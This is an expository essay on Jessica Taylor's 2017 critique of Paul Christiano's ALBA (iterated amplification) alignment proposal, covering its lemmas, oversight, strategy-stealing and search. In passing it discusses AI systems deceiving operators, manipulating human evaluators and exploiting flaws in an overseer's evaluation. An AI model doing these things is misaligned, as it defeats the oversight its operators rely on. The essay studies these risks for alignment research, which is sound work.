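# Jessica Taylor's 2017 assessment of Paul Christiano's alignment agenda

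## The post and the proposal it judged

In July 2017 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor published an assessment of Paul Christiano's plan for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Christiano called the plan ALBA, for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization". It was a procedure for training a powerful AI system in rounds, with the system from each round helping to supervise the training of a stronger successor. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor (2017) credited ALBA with improving her grasp of alignment a good deal, but judged it "seriously incomplete and difficult to make further theoretical progress on".

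Taylor had studied computer science at Stanford and then worked as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe advanced AI. She already knew ALBA's field. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had surveyed eight research areas relevant to keeping increasingly autonomous learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. Christiano came from learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. Introducing him on a podcast, Filan (2021) says he finished his doctorate in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI, though MIRI already called him an OpenAI researcher in a newsletter from early 2017.

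The post is dated 16 July 2017 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers use. It does not link to Taylor's blog, Unstable Ontology, which hosts many of her later essays. In a note at the top, Taylor states that she was not employed at MIRI when she wrote the post; nine days later, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced her departure. In a second note, she calls her opinions "strong and weakly held", meaning that she would state them forcefully but give them up readily. The post is therefore her own view, formed partly at MIRI, rather than an official MIRI assessment. MIRI (2017) also reported holding a research workshop on the agenda.

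Christiano replied in the comments that he mostly agreed with her characterization of his position, and he listed some corrections and disagreements. The post is therefore a fairly reliable guide to what he was proposing, and the argument is largely about whether the proposal would work.

### Messy AI and principled AI

Taylor had described the wider dispute in January 2017, writing that Christiano and MIRI had long disagreed over which kind of AI alignment researchers should try to align. One candidate was "messy" AI, produced by gradient descent (the series of small automatic adjustments that trains a neural network) or by brute-force search. Nobody designs the reasoning inside such a system, and nobody may understand it. The other was "principled" AI, which people would build from theories of good reasoning resembling Bayesian probability theory. She used "MIRI" as shorthand for three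 of its researchers whose views she thought were similar.

Both sides expected that a mind picked at random from the possible ones would have goals far from human goals, and that a highly advanced system would by default gather resources and deceive its operators. Both also doubted that anyone could patch such problems one at a time. They differed in their intuitions about research, which Taylor set out in lists.

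Taylor thought MIRI's programme, known as agent foundations, rested partly on the intuition that a confusion can be resolved by finding the algorithm underneath it. Much of the puzzle of free will, for example, goes away once someone works out what kind of mental procedure would make a creature feel that it has free will. Intelligence might be understood in the same way. Her example was minimax, the classic game-playing rule that picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a cleaned-up version of how a person plans ahead in a game, and someone could have found it by watching that planning closely. The makers of an AI built on such rules could explain why it acts as it does. A second intuition was that skipping this work only hides the confusion. If engineers train a neural network to guess which mathematical statements are true, they get guesses but learn little about how to reason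 under uncertainty about mathematics, because whatever the answer is, it is now inside the network.

Christiano had different intuitions. His experience of technical research led him to expect nearly every problem to be either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can state. In statistics, for example, no one can guarantee that a model fitted to one population will work on a visibly different one, because the data cannot show which models will carry over. Someone who expects this of alignment will propose a full solution, look for an obstruction that makes it fail, and repeat. Christiano's other main intuition was that safety researchers, as a small fraction of AI researchers, are unlikely to invent the most capable methods themselves, so they should learn to build an aligned system from whatever method works best. Taylor called an aligned system competitive if it is nearly as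 efficient as the other systems, aligned or not, that people could build. Christiano wanted competitive alignment for any AI technique that came along.

She found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling. In January she was still "somewhat optimistic" about Christiano's approach and pessimistic about the alternatives, and she reported that nobody had yet found a fundamental obstruction to any of ALBA's parts. She thought the programmes might fit together, with agent foundations supplying impractically slow algorithms for good reasoning and something like ALBA turning them into efficient systems. Her reservation was that finding one good AI design may be far easier than finding a method that converts any unaligned design into an aligned one. Her doubts had grown by the time she wrote the July post.

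### How ALBA trains a system

A person can train an AI by rating what it does, but once the AI's work goes beyond what the person can assess, high ratings no longer show that the work is good. ALBA addresses this by using the system produced at each stage of training to build a better rater for the next stage.

The first learner, A¹, is weak and fast. A human overseer scores its actions, and training pushes A¹ towards the actions that would get the highest score. "Approval-maximization" in the name refers to this step. A participant in the forum discussion under a post titled *ALBA* pointed out that each learner aims only at its next score, not at the sum of its scores over time. A¹ therefore has no reason to make long-term plans of its own. All the foresight comes from the overseer, who has to recognize when an action is good because of what it leads to next year and score it higher. At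 this stage, A¹ can't do anything more effectively than the human could, only faster.

The next step is amplification, which uses many calls to a weak system, along with extra time and tools, to make a slower system that gives better answers. In ALBA, many copies of A¹ work together using a shared external memory, and the combined system is called B¹. In the most general version Christiano described in 2016, a copy can start more copies, send them questions, pass them pointers to data in the shared memory, and run programs on that data. He imagined a learner that takes one second to respond and an amplified process that may take a day.

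Christiano's own illustration used a much smaller time allowance, about twenty seconds, and had a person do the organising. The person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but the weak system A replies that it does not know. The person then asks how to measure solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Asked how much of each dissolves in a litre, A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides one figure by the other and reports that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. A could answer the original question only with help breaking it up. The amplified system, which Christiano wrote as A⁺, is the whole procedure, including the person and the pauses.

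A⁺ is too slow to use for everyday work, which is why ALBA has a second half. Distillation means training a fast system to do what the slow amplified one would do or would approve of. B¹ takes over the job of overseer from the human and supplies the scores that train a new learner, A². Since B¹ can evaluate actions better than the human could alone, A² can become more capable than A¹ was. Copies of A² then make up B², which trains A³. The critic who wrote the post *ALBA* labelled the original human B⁰, a convenient piece of notation because it makes every round alike:

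B⁰ (the human) → A¹ → B¹ → A² → B² → … → Aᴺ

Each A is used to build the next B, which then trains the next A. People stop after N rounds and use Aᴺ.

The same gradual build-up is meant to settle design questions that nobody could answer at the outset, such as what a learner should store in its long-term memory. According to the forum post *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems*, the operators need only decide at the start what a fairly weak learner should remember, and can decide later for stronger learners with help from the one they have just trained. The post describes this as a real reason for optimism, but also as one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA, where most of the alignment problem might be hiding. The same concern could apply to several other steps.

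Nobody had run any of this with a capable AI. Christiano wrote the procedure out as a program in *alba*, a public code repository, with the AI capabilities mocked up, to specify exactly how the proposed system would work. In his introduction to the code, he describes the system as theoretical for now and admits to "deal-breaking problems".

### Two lemmas and an induction

Christiano's argument that Aᴺ would be aligned, even though no human could check its work, depends on the concept of being "aligned at capacity c". A system is aligned at capacity c if it serves its user as well as an ideally motivated system with the same ability and information would. A weak system can qualify even if it gives poor advice because it knows very little, but no system qualifies if its advice is poor because it serves some other end. Replying to the critical post in the *ALBA* discussion, Christiano described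 an aligned agent as one that is "doing its best" to do what we want, and said he meant this to hold for every input, including strange ones. He granted that the notion was informal and that his whole approach might well break down at that point.

The argument then depends on two claims. He called them lemmas, meaning intermediate results used to prove a larger one, although he had proved neither. Here cₙ is the capacity of the learner Aⁿ, and bₙ is the capacity of Bⁿ, the slow system made from copies of Aⁿ.

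- The Bootstrapping Lemma: if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cₙ, then Bⁿ is aligned at the higher capacity bₙ. Amplifying a well-meaning system makes it abler and leaves it well-meaning.
- The Oversight Lemma: if Bⁿ is aligned at capacity bₙ, and bₙ is far enough above the capacity of the learner it is training, then that learner, Aⁿ⁺¹, comes out aligned at its own capacity cₙ₊₁. A good enough overseer produces a well-meaning student.

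The rest of the argument is by induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. The human is trivially aligned with themselves and is more capable than the weak learner A¹, so by the Oversight Lemma A¹ is aligned. By the Bootstrapping Lemma, B¹ is also aligned, and is more capable than A¹. Applying the Oversight Lemma to B¹ shows that A² is aligned, and the same two steps repeat up to Aᴺ.

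The capacities must satisfy cₙ < cₙ₊₁ < bₙ. Each new learner must be more capable than the last, or the rounds achieve nothing, and less capable than its overseer, or the Oversight Lemma does not apply. Amplification must therefore add more capacity in each round than the overseer needs as a margin. Reaching Aᴺ takes 2N − 1 applications of the lemmas, or nineteen for ten rounds, and if any one of them fails, the argument no longer supports any later system.

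Taylor named three things that would have to work: amplification, informed oversight and red teams. The Bootstrapping Lemma is about amplification, and the Oversight Lemma needs the other two. Informed oversight means giving the overseer enough insight into the learner's computation to judge its actions correctly, since an overseer who sees only the finished action may miss what is wrong with it. Red teams are people or systems that search for the rare inputs on which a trained learner would fail badly, so that training can include them. Taylor thought each of these was plausible, but she did not think anyone had a strong model showing that any of them would work.

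### What it would cost, and what became of the name

ALBA seems to require a lot of computation, because it bases a one-second decision on a day-long deliberation. Christiano nevertheless hoped it would need little more than ordinary training does, because developers whose AI was safe but slow would lose out to those who skipped the scheme. Two reasons support this hope.

The slow systems run during training. People then deploy Aᴺ, a trained learner that should run about as fast as an unaligned learner of the same kind. If a learner can do well from scores on a small sample of its decisions, the overseer can spend a very long time on each decision in the sample. Suppose the learner makes ten million one-second decisions and the overseer checks one of them for a full day, or 86,400 seconds. The checking adds less than one percent to the running time, provided a second of the overseer's time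 uses no more resources than a second of the learner's. This saving depends on the learner behaving as well on the unchecked decisions as on the checked one, which is a demanding requirement for a learning algorithm.

ALBA aligns only systems that get their abilities by learning. It assumes that somebody else will make other ingredients, such as search and logic, safe and efficient.

Christiano was still changing his terminology in these years. He had called one step "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification" before dropping both terms as too broad and settling on "capability amplification". By mid-2018 the whole scheme had a new name too. Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarized it under that title and compared it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network many times to find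 better moves, and a training step teaches the network to pick those moves directly. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The comparison is limited because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss that anyone can verify, while ALBA is for tasks that offer no such score.

Taylor's post, written before the name changed, discusses ALBA by name throughout, but the loop she judged is the one later readers know as "iterated amplification." That was the usual term by August 2019, when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* took place. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, published in July 2018 and endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable account of his views, refers readers to Cotra for an introduction and lists Taylor's posts among the good earlier discussions.

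## Taylor's reading of the agenda as a strategy for competing with bad actors

Taylor opens *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* by defining alignment broadly, as roughly the problem of getting a combined system of people and computers to do something good. Alignment research looks at what such a system is doing at its higher levels, which makes it a kind of strategy. People in large organisations were working out rules by hand long before machines did, so she expected history, law, economics and political philosophy to offer useful intuitions and make the problem feel less remote.

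On this view, Christiano's agenda had an advantage over MIRI's agent foundations programme. Taylor said it "goes for the throat" because Christiano tries to solve the whole problem, so critics have an actual strategy to examine. Agent foundations instead gave her a list of research questions about strategy.

### The nine assumptions

Taylor then wrote down the strategic beliefs that she thought lay behind the agenda. She called her list a caricature, since it did not fully match Christiano's views, but thought it stated their background philosophy strongly. It depends on two terms. An agent's expansion strategy is the way it gains influence, and its payload is what it finally does with that influence. In paraphrase, the assumptions are:

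1. Agents act in two phases. They first gain as much influence as they can, and then use it to fulfil their values.
2. Any strategy divides into an expansion strategy and a payload, and in principle either can change without the other.
3. An agent's power at the end of the first phase depends on how much it started with and how well its expansion strategy works.
4. The outcome is good if agents with good payloads then hold the vast majority of power.
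5. Almost all powerful actors start with good values, in the sense that they intend to choose a good payload.
6. Choosing one is not hard. An actor could, for example, specify a social arrangement that would reflect and arrive at good moral conclusions.
7. Powerful actors cannot coordinate, so each must expand independently.
8. Some powerful actors have bad values.
9. Good actors can foresee and copy the expansion strategies of bad ones while keeping their own payload.

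Suppose that good actors own 95 percent of the world's capital and a bad actor owns 5 percent. The bad actor hands its money to an AI that seeks only profit, and its capital doubles every year. The good actors use slower methods and double theirs every two years. After ten years, the bad actor's capital has grown 1,024-fold and the good actors' only 32-fold, so the bad actor owns about 63 percent of the total. The good actors cannot prevent this by agreement, because the list rules out coordination. But they can build an AI that invests just as well and leaves its owners in control of the proceeds. Everyone's capital then doubles yearly, so the good actors still own 95 percent after ten years, and the outcome is good if they also choose good payloads.

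Copying therefore protects the actors' initial shares. Taylor saw this as Christiano's general approach of finding a system that would do something bad, then creating an equally powerful one that would do something good. Christiano later wrote a post about the idea, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

Taylor also proved a simple version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Her players compete for shares of a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose one coalition has three quarters of the players and knows the policy of the remaining quarter. It can split into three teams, each as large as the opposing side, and have each team independently follow the opposing side's policy. All four teams now play the same way, so each can expect a quarter of the total, and the large coalition can expect three quarters. This works regardless of what the players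 don't know about their environment. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure that fraction of the total.

The guarantee rises in steps, from a half to two thirds to three quarters. A commenter pointed out that it cannot be improved, because in some games a coalition just short of two thirds can get no more than half. Taylor identified a more practical difficulty, which is that the best way to gain resources in reality depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A good actor would therefore have to copy how the rival turns circumstances into a plan, and she did not know how to read another agent's policy in that form.

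### What power does to the people who gain it

Taylor first criticized the division into phases. She thought it broadly correct for fully automated systems that people can program as they like, but broadly incorrect for systems that include humans, because power can corrupt people. In the example, the owners who match their rival for ten years become enormously rich and may no longer want what they wanted at the start, so the payload could change even if the AI served them faithfully throughout.

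Christiano's comment under the post doesn't answer this. The closest thing to an answer is in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed a year later. The FAQ concedes that the agenda might lead to a world dictatorship, but says this would still be better than an AI killing everyone. It treats how to avoid tyranny as an extremely important question, but a separate one from how to build powerful AI that stays under its operators' control. Taylor's fourth assumption is about good outcomes, and her criticism counts against the argument that copying will produce them. It has much less force against the much narrower claim that humans will remain in charge.

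### Coordination and the actor who refuses

Taylor also thought that powerful actors can coordinate. She suggested that altruism derives in some sense from strategies for coordination, so altruists should be better at cooperating than other people. If so, good actors have an option besides matching every move their rivals make.

Christiano denied that he had assumed otherwise. He argued that even if coalitions worked perfectly, a weak actor who stood to gain from open competition would decline to join unless the others offered "extremely generous terms". He did not see how this would change unless the strong used force. In the figures above, the bad actor owns 5 percent but expects 63 percent if the race goes ahead, so it would have no reason to accept an offer to freeze everyone's share at its present level.

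This is a good argument against relying on goodwill among the strong, but it leaves out several things that could change the weak actor's mind, including threats short of force. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model schemes that deter groups from blocking an arrangement by making future promises and punishments depend on past behaviour. A firm that needs its neighbours' chips and customers every year may accept ordinary terms if it would lose that trade by refusing. The threat is weaker if the firm expects to be so far ahead soon that it will no longer need anyone else.

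Exclusion can work even in a single round. In another game from *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, each player picks one of k actions, and those who picked the most popular action divide the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on an action chosen at random, an outsider has a 1 in k chance of matching it. With a hundred actions, all the outsiders together can expect at most 1 percent of the prize. Firms do something similar when they agree on a technical standard and keep it from a competitor. Taylor also noted that the secret may not last, because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it.

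Christiano's claim about force is therefore too strong, unless he would count an embargo as force. His practical conclusion is easier to defend. He described alignment as a first line of defence or a complement to approaches like regulation, thought it reasonably likely that strong actors would use force, and agreed that good coordination can generally make up for technical weakness. A coalition that relies on sanctions has to notice the danger early and stay united, and competitive AI of its own would give it more time. Such AI might also help the coalition form. In one scenario in the FAQ, two countries in an arms race build AI assistants that remain under their operators' control and help negotiate a treaty.

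The two were closer on altruism. Christiano regarded concern for future generations as a "spandrel", biologists' term for a by-product of other traits, and said it does not come from coordination strategies. He granted that many other parts of altruism do resemble coordination, and that this gives some initial reason for optimism about reaching a bargain that captures all the available gains. The disagreement matters because the outcome both of them cared about lies mostly in the future, and people who cooperate well with one another could still agree on something that neglects their descendants.

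### Whether power has a single measure

Assumption 3 treats power as a single quantity, which Taylor called highly misleading. Resources and knowledge are different, and someone who knows a lot can be influential without owning much. Gaining resources can even make a person's beliefs less accurate, because other people then have more reason to deceive them.

Christiano replied that he did not rely on a single scale. By "total influence" he meant the outcome of competition and bargaining, taking both knowledge and resources into account. When he wrote of an AI being able to "win in a fistfight", he meant every kind of contest, including science, persuasion and war. This makes the idea coherent, but defining influence by the result of the contest gives a good actor little help in deciding beforehand what to acquire.

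Taylor had worked out a partial remedy in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. She imagined that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, nobody knows which, and each colour needs its own kind of solar panel. Someone who buys only green-absorbing panels will be powerful if the sun turns green and weak if it turns blue, so no single number describes their power. If the user has no opinion about which colour is likelier, an AI can still protect them by matching the market. If 60 percent of all the panels people buy absorb green light, it spends 60 percent of the user's panel budget on green and 40 percent on blue. A user with a tenth of the market then produces a tenth of the energy whichever colour the sun turns.

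Taylor generalized this into a method of estimating which types of power an unaligned AI would try to acquire, then building an aligned AI that acquires the same types for its user. If someone can make that estimate, the method answers much of her objection, but not her point about deception. An aligned AI that makes its owner rich by copying a rival also makes the owner a more attractive target for liars, and neither the method nor Christiano's reply protects against that.

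### Too few good actors

Taylor's last criticism was that most powerful interests today would probably not choose a good payload, mainly because they do not think well about such abstract questions. Given how confused philosophy still is, she thought it somewhat likely that nobody is currently a good actor in this sense. Good actors would therefore need "asymmetric" strategies that work for them and not for everybody else, unlike copying, which anyone can do.

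Her most damaging point concerns good actors who start with a minority of the capital. If the earlier figures are reversed, so that good actors begin with 5 percent and the rest belongs to people who would use it badly, the good actors finish with 5 percent even if they copy every expansion strategy perfectly. Taylor's theorem has the same limit. She called it good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned with human values, but showed that no comparable guarantee exists for a minority.

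Christiano does not answer this criticism in his comment either. The FAQ again treats it as a separate matter, conceding that philosophically incompetent humans might waste most of the future's potential value. It also offers some hope that AI assistants would help. A thousand competent people working for ten years could make substantial progress on hard philosophical questions, and an assistant might do similar work faster and more cheaply, though this would help only those powerful actors who wanted to ask.

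### What Taylor accepted, and her estimate in August

Taylor strongly agreed with many of Christiano's intuitions. She thought it quite useful to try to solve the whole alignment problem at once, although this tends to produce intractable research problems and other people should try other approaches. Despite her criticism of the two phases, she found that dividing an AI system into expansion strategy and payload usually explains more than dividing it into beliefs and values. She valued his attention to the big strategic picture and to how a system behaves in the limit, and found his research helpful for reasoning about learning and control. She also expected corrigibility, meaning that a system helps its overseers correct it and stay in control, to become an important tool for analysing systems of humans and computers.

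Corrigibility is central to Taylor's follow-up of 20 August 2017, which is about "autopoietic" systems, meaning those that can maintain and reproduce themselves and may expand indefinitely. Examples include a human civilization and an economy of robots that mine, build and repair without help, but not a moon base that depends on supplies from Earth. Taylor thought that an autopoietic AI system that had to think with little or no human input (she suggested a rough threshold of less than a million hours in total) would in effect have to work out what is good by itself.

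Taylor understood Christiano to be proposing a system that starts from human civilization, grows without human oversight, and still ends up doing things that people would find good. Corrigibility would have to keep the system's values from drifting as it grew. She thought this would require solving very difficult philosophical problems, and she could not tell whether they were easier or harder than the ones MIRI's plan would raise. She agreed with Christiano that if alignment turns out not to be very hard, corrigibility is probably the reason.

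Christiano answered that a system can stay competitive while using a lot of human work later, as long as it needs little now. He also doubted that near-term philosophical mistakes would destroy much expected value. If he was right on the first point, human guidance need not run out as the system grows, and Taylor's picture of a civilization that occasionally pauses to ask a question would be too bleak.

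Taylor's "snap judgment" was that humanity had about a 1 percent chance of solving the problem within 20 years. When a commenter objected that this seemed low because many separate approaches might succeed, she raised it to 2 percent and said she was not sure what had caused the change. She based the low figure on her own attempts at the problem, in which she had made incremental progress but not, she thought, on the really hard parts.

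## Whether the scheme can match AI that reasons as well as learns

To copy a rival's strategy, good actors need an aligned version of whatever makes the rival powerful. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, Taylor objected that ALBA could provide this only for abilities that come from learning, a limit Christiano had already acknowledged. She considered this gap serious because agents reason as well as learn.

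### Tasks with and without feedback

ALBA can learn to recognize objects in photographs because the learner can get feedback. If it labels a dog as a cat, someone can tell it the right answer, and training adjusts it. No one can supply the right answers this way in philosophy. People can rate a philosophical argument, but their ratings don't fully explain how people do philosophy, because a rater already needs some way to tell a good argument from a bad one. Taylor compared learning to the work of an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed while knowing fairly little about it, whereas an entrepreneur has to reason about the project itself to make it work.

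She had given a more exact version of the distinction in January 2017. A task is a learning problem if the AI has to output some information and people could score that output with less than about two weeks of labour. Translating a contract would qualify, since a bilingual lawyer could check the result in a few days, but deciding what people owe to future generations would not. The definition depends on how much labour it takes to check an answer, regardless of how much thinking went into producing it.

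Taylor expected some rules of reasoning to work beyond the tasks that people can check. Astronomers, for instance, make predictions about galaxies that nobody can observe up close. A developer could search by brute force for systems that reason well on small tasks and hope they also do well on large ones, but Taylor warned that the result might be misaligned. To keep up with such systems, an aligned system would need its own way of acquiring good rules. She reported that Christiano mostly agreed and favoured theoretical work on the problem, though he would have approached it differently from MIRI.

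In July she described three kinds of AI that people might expect to be powerful without being able to explain that power as learning:

- Engineers might organize a system very much like a human brain and expect it to behave like one, even though nobody had fully explained the brain's intelligence as a form of learning.
- Natural selection might produce a system in a single large world. If people could split that world into many small ones, they might treat each as a separate hypothesis and keep the best, much as a learning algorithm does, but splitting it might make the process far less efficient.
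- People might come to understand reasoning well enough to build a system that follows their account of it.

Taylor thought that nobody could analyse any of these well enough for ALBA to produce an aligned equivalent.

### Why Christiano started with learning

Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, but gave three reasons for working on learning anyway. It was the dominant component of powerful AI at the time, which made it more urgent and easier to study. He thought it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. And when he tried to analyse evolution, brain-inspired designs or reasoning, he got stuck on the learning part.

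His last reason responds directly to Taylor's examples. If engineers copy the layout of a brain and then train the copy, they still need a safe way to train it. Taylor also recalled Christiano suggesting that evolution might be a combination of selection and deliberation, and that analysing it this way might show how to build an aligned version. These are good reasons to study learning first, but they don't show that ALBA could match the systems Taylor described, because a safe learning method might be necessary but not sufficient.

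Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who often wrote about alignment on LessWrong, asked in the comments why learning had to be aligned. He suggested that it might only need to be understood and behave well enough to use safely inside a larger design with search and logic. Christiano answered that a learned component would need to be something like benign or corrigible in either case. He also thought that someone could build an entire AI from learning alone, through evolution or model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without building an explicit model of the world to plan with. He considered this more likely than any other single possibility, but still not particularly likely.

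Other designs would add whatever useful techniques researchers discovered. Christiano said that search could fit into ALBA "in a straightforward way". He thought the main obstacle was achieving security amplification, which means combining copies of a vulnerable system into a slower one that is harder to fool. ALBA already needed this, but search makes it more urgent. Suppose that one plan in a million looks excellent only because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Someone who considers ten plans will almost certainly not encounter one of these, but a search through ten million will find about ten and may rank them at the top. Christiano was less specific about logic. He found it hard to say what a useful technique would look like beyond running the agent for longer, which ALBA can also do.

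Wei Dai did not see how the extension to search would work and guessed that Taylor didn't either, since she had written that ALBA competes only with adversaries who use learning. He asked Christiano, or anyone else who understood the extension, to write a post explaining it.

### A partial answer on search

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, dated 19 October 2017, is the closest thing to the post Wei Dai wanted, although it does not mention the request. It makes the comparison with AlphaGo Zero that Cotra later used. AlphaGo Zero searches for 1,600 steps before choosing a move, guided by its predictions of which move the search will choose and which player will win. Christiano treated this search as the amplification step, so the post shows where search would go in a scheme like ALBA.

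It doesn't show how to make the search safe. Christiano wrote that using this kind of search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting a nearly aligned system "think longer" might preserve it. In March 2017 he had also named reinforcement learning with extensive planning as a likely obstacle for his programme. So "straightforward" seems to describe how the parts fit together, with most of the safety problem still to solve.

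A game of Go also ends with a definite result, which stops the program's predictions from drifting too far from reality even if both sides play badly. Christiano agreed with a commenter that this made AlphaGo Zero better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general.

By April 2018 Christiano had stated his ambitions more narrowly. In *Prize for probable problems*, he wrote that the long-term goal should be an aligned counterpart to every powerful AI technique, but that for the time being he was trying to compete only with model-free reinforcement learning and the planning-based kind used in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. This largely concedes Taylor's claim about what ALBA could match, though Christiano still thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI and some of the hardest to align.

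The discussion that followed covered search in more detail. A system looking for a string of ten zeros and ones that passes some test may have to try all 1,024 possibilities. Training can teach the next system shortcuts, which leave it enough time to search for longer strings, and the process can then repeat. One commenter doubted that the shortcuts would carry over. If the system learns to guess the first digit, it can halve the work on ten-digit strings. But suppose it handles eleven digits by having one copy of itself search the strings that start with 0 and another search those that start with 1. Each copy is given the first digit, so the shortcut is useless, and the two may still have to try 2,048 strings between them.

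Another commenter proposed that the system also learn to estimate how likely each partial string is to lead to a solution, so that it could try the more promising half first, as AlphaGo Zero does with its prediction of the winner. This would reduce the average time but not the worst-case time. It would also miss some shortcuts, such as a special procedure for producing good guesses, though a sufficiently capable learner might apply that procedure to longer strings by itself. The commenter was not sure that the proposal solved the whole problem, and thought that imperfectly learned shortcuts might create their own alignment problems.

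The scheme may have difficulty keeping up even with AI that only learns. In March 2017 Christiano put the chance that his basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post was more pessimistic about a narrow version of the scheme. He gave a 5 percent chance that an aligned system with general abilities would take at most twice as long to develop as an unaligned one, and a 60 percent chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He had no strong evidence for these numbers, but based them on his view that developers who accept safety restrictions will find less capable systems than those who don't.

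### Answers that nobody can check

In *Learning and logic*, Christiano had written about the problem of missing feedback. One of his examples is finding the mass of the Higgs boson, where the learner has no external check on whether it has succeeded. The same problem arises in a simple form in logic, where people can state a claim precisely and still have no practical way to find out whether it is true.

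One response is to train a system on claims that people can settle, then trust it on harder ones. Christiano was sceptical, because nobody could tell whether its answers on the harder claims were right. He thought the approach might work for something simple like multiplication, but judging logical claims in general takes many different abilities. He would not have been surprised if a system that did well on easy claims behaved very strangely on hard ones.

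Christiano sketched an alternative with two learners. P assigns probabilities to claims, and A searches for contradictions among them. Suppose P gives claim X a probability of 60 percent. A can then request probabilities for "X and Y" and "X and not Y", which should add up to 60 percent. If P assigns them 20 and 30 percent, P receives a penalty and A receives a reward, even though nobody knows whether X is true. P will never eliminate every contradiction, so the scheme depends heavily on whether A's queries are relevant to what people want to know. Christiano had no good way of ensuring this, and he considered the scheme useless without one.

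Christiano also considered training a judge on human evaluations, so that the system could handle any question that makes sense to people. This might include philosophical questions, but a powerful A would then have an incentive to manipulate or deceive the human evaluators. His own analysis lends considerable support to Taylor's objection on tasks without feedback.

Amplification offers another way around the lack of feedback. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems, so it can work without feedback on the whole task as long as people can divide the task and recognize good answers to the pieces. In philosophy, however, the pieces may be as contentious as the whole. For example, someone could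 break an argument about future generations into ten premises and still have no way to check the disputed one.

### Learned reasoning since 2025

Developers now use learning to produce reasoning, which makes Taylor's contrast between the two harder to maintain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required format without prescribing a method of reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote out longer working before it answered.

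Mathematics also shows how much Taylor's definition of a learning problem can cover. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Finding the proof took a great deal of reasoning, but people can check a proof once they have it. Nine mathematicians would exceed two weeks of labour if they each spent two working days checking, so that limit may be tight. A proof written for a computer to check can take much less labour to verify.

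These results favour Christiano's view that learning was the most important thing to study. Developers got strong reasoning by training general-purpose learners, without first having the explicit understanding of reasoning that Taylor thought people might build into a system. But the results don't show that ALBA could produce an equally strong system. Training that rewards only correct answers can lead a model to steps that no overseer would have thought of, and ALBA would need an overseer able to recognize that those steps are good. Success in mathematics also doesn't show whether learning poses harder safety problems than other techniques.

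The question of how far an AI can go in learning to reason without learning in ways people can check had already come up in 2018, when a commenter asked Christiano where he drew the line between a reinforcement learner's internal thinking and another AI technique it has learned to imitate. Christiano replied that he was trying to match the training algorithm, not everything the resulting agent might eventually do. He suggested asking whether the same problem would arise if a trustworthy human took the AI's place. If it would, he considered it a separate problem. This keeps the research manageable, but a rival benefits from everything its AI learns to do, including abilities that Christiano's test would exclude.

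Philosophy remains the better example for Taylor's argument. Practice with proofs might help a model notice hidden assumptions or conclusions that don't follow, and people can check some of that, but they have much more trouble checking whether the premises are true. If philosophers grade a model's arguments and its scores rise, its arguments may have become sounder, or only more persuasive to philosophers. Anyone training an unaligned system would face the same difficulty, so ALBA's lack of a reliable score for philosophy doesn't by itself put it behind its rivals. It would fall behind if a rival's skill at checkable tasks happened to carry over to philosophy and ALBA's did not, and it might be very hard for people to tell if this had happened.

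## Whether amplification keeps a system capable and aligned

In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor objected that arguments showing only that something is plausible are hard to act on, because they rarely come with the strong models people need to prove anything. She made an exception for easy domains such as mathematics and puzzle games, where search procedures can settle a question one way or the other, but alignment did not look to her like one of these. She did not claim that either of ALBA's two lemmas was false.

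To prove that amplification works, someone would have to model people as reasoners with limited time and computing power, then show what a group of them could achieve. The limiting case is HCH, Christiano's idealised question-answerer, in which a human can consult copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Taylor knew of no model of an agent under which HCH would work. Even with such a model, she thought it would be quite hard to show that humans fit it. Informed oversight needs the same kind of model, and red teams require comparing the team's abilities with the learner's.

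Taylor thought much of the difficulty arose because ALBA aligns learners, but amplification depends on deliberation, or thinking a question through over time. Even a complete theory of learning would therefore not cover deliberation, the process that supervises the learners.

### Work that no single copy understands

Christiano himself had described a hard case for amplification in October 2016. In it, workers must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each works for only one day and none has seen calculus before. There may be nothing a worker could read in a day that would teach them relativity. The understanding would then have to be spread across many workers, who would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

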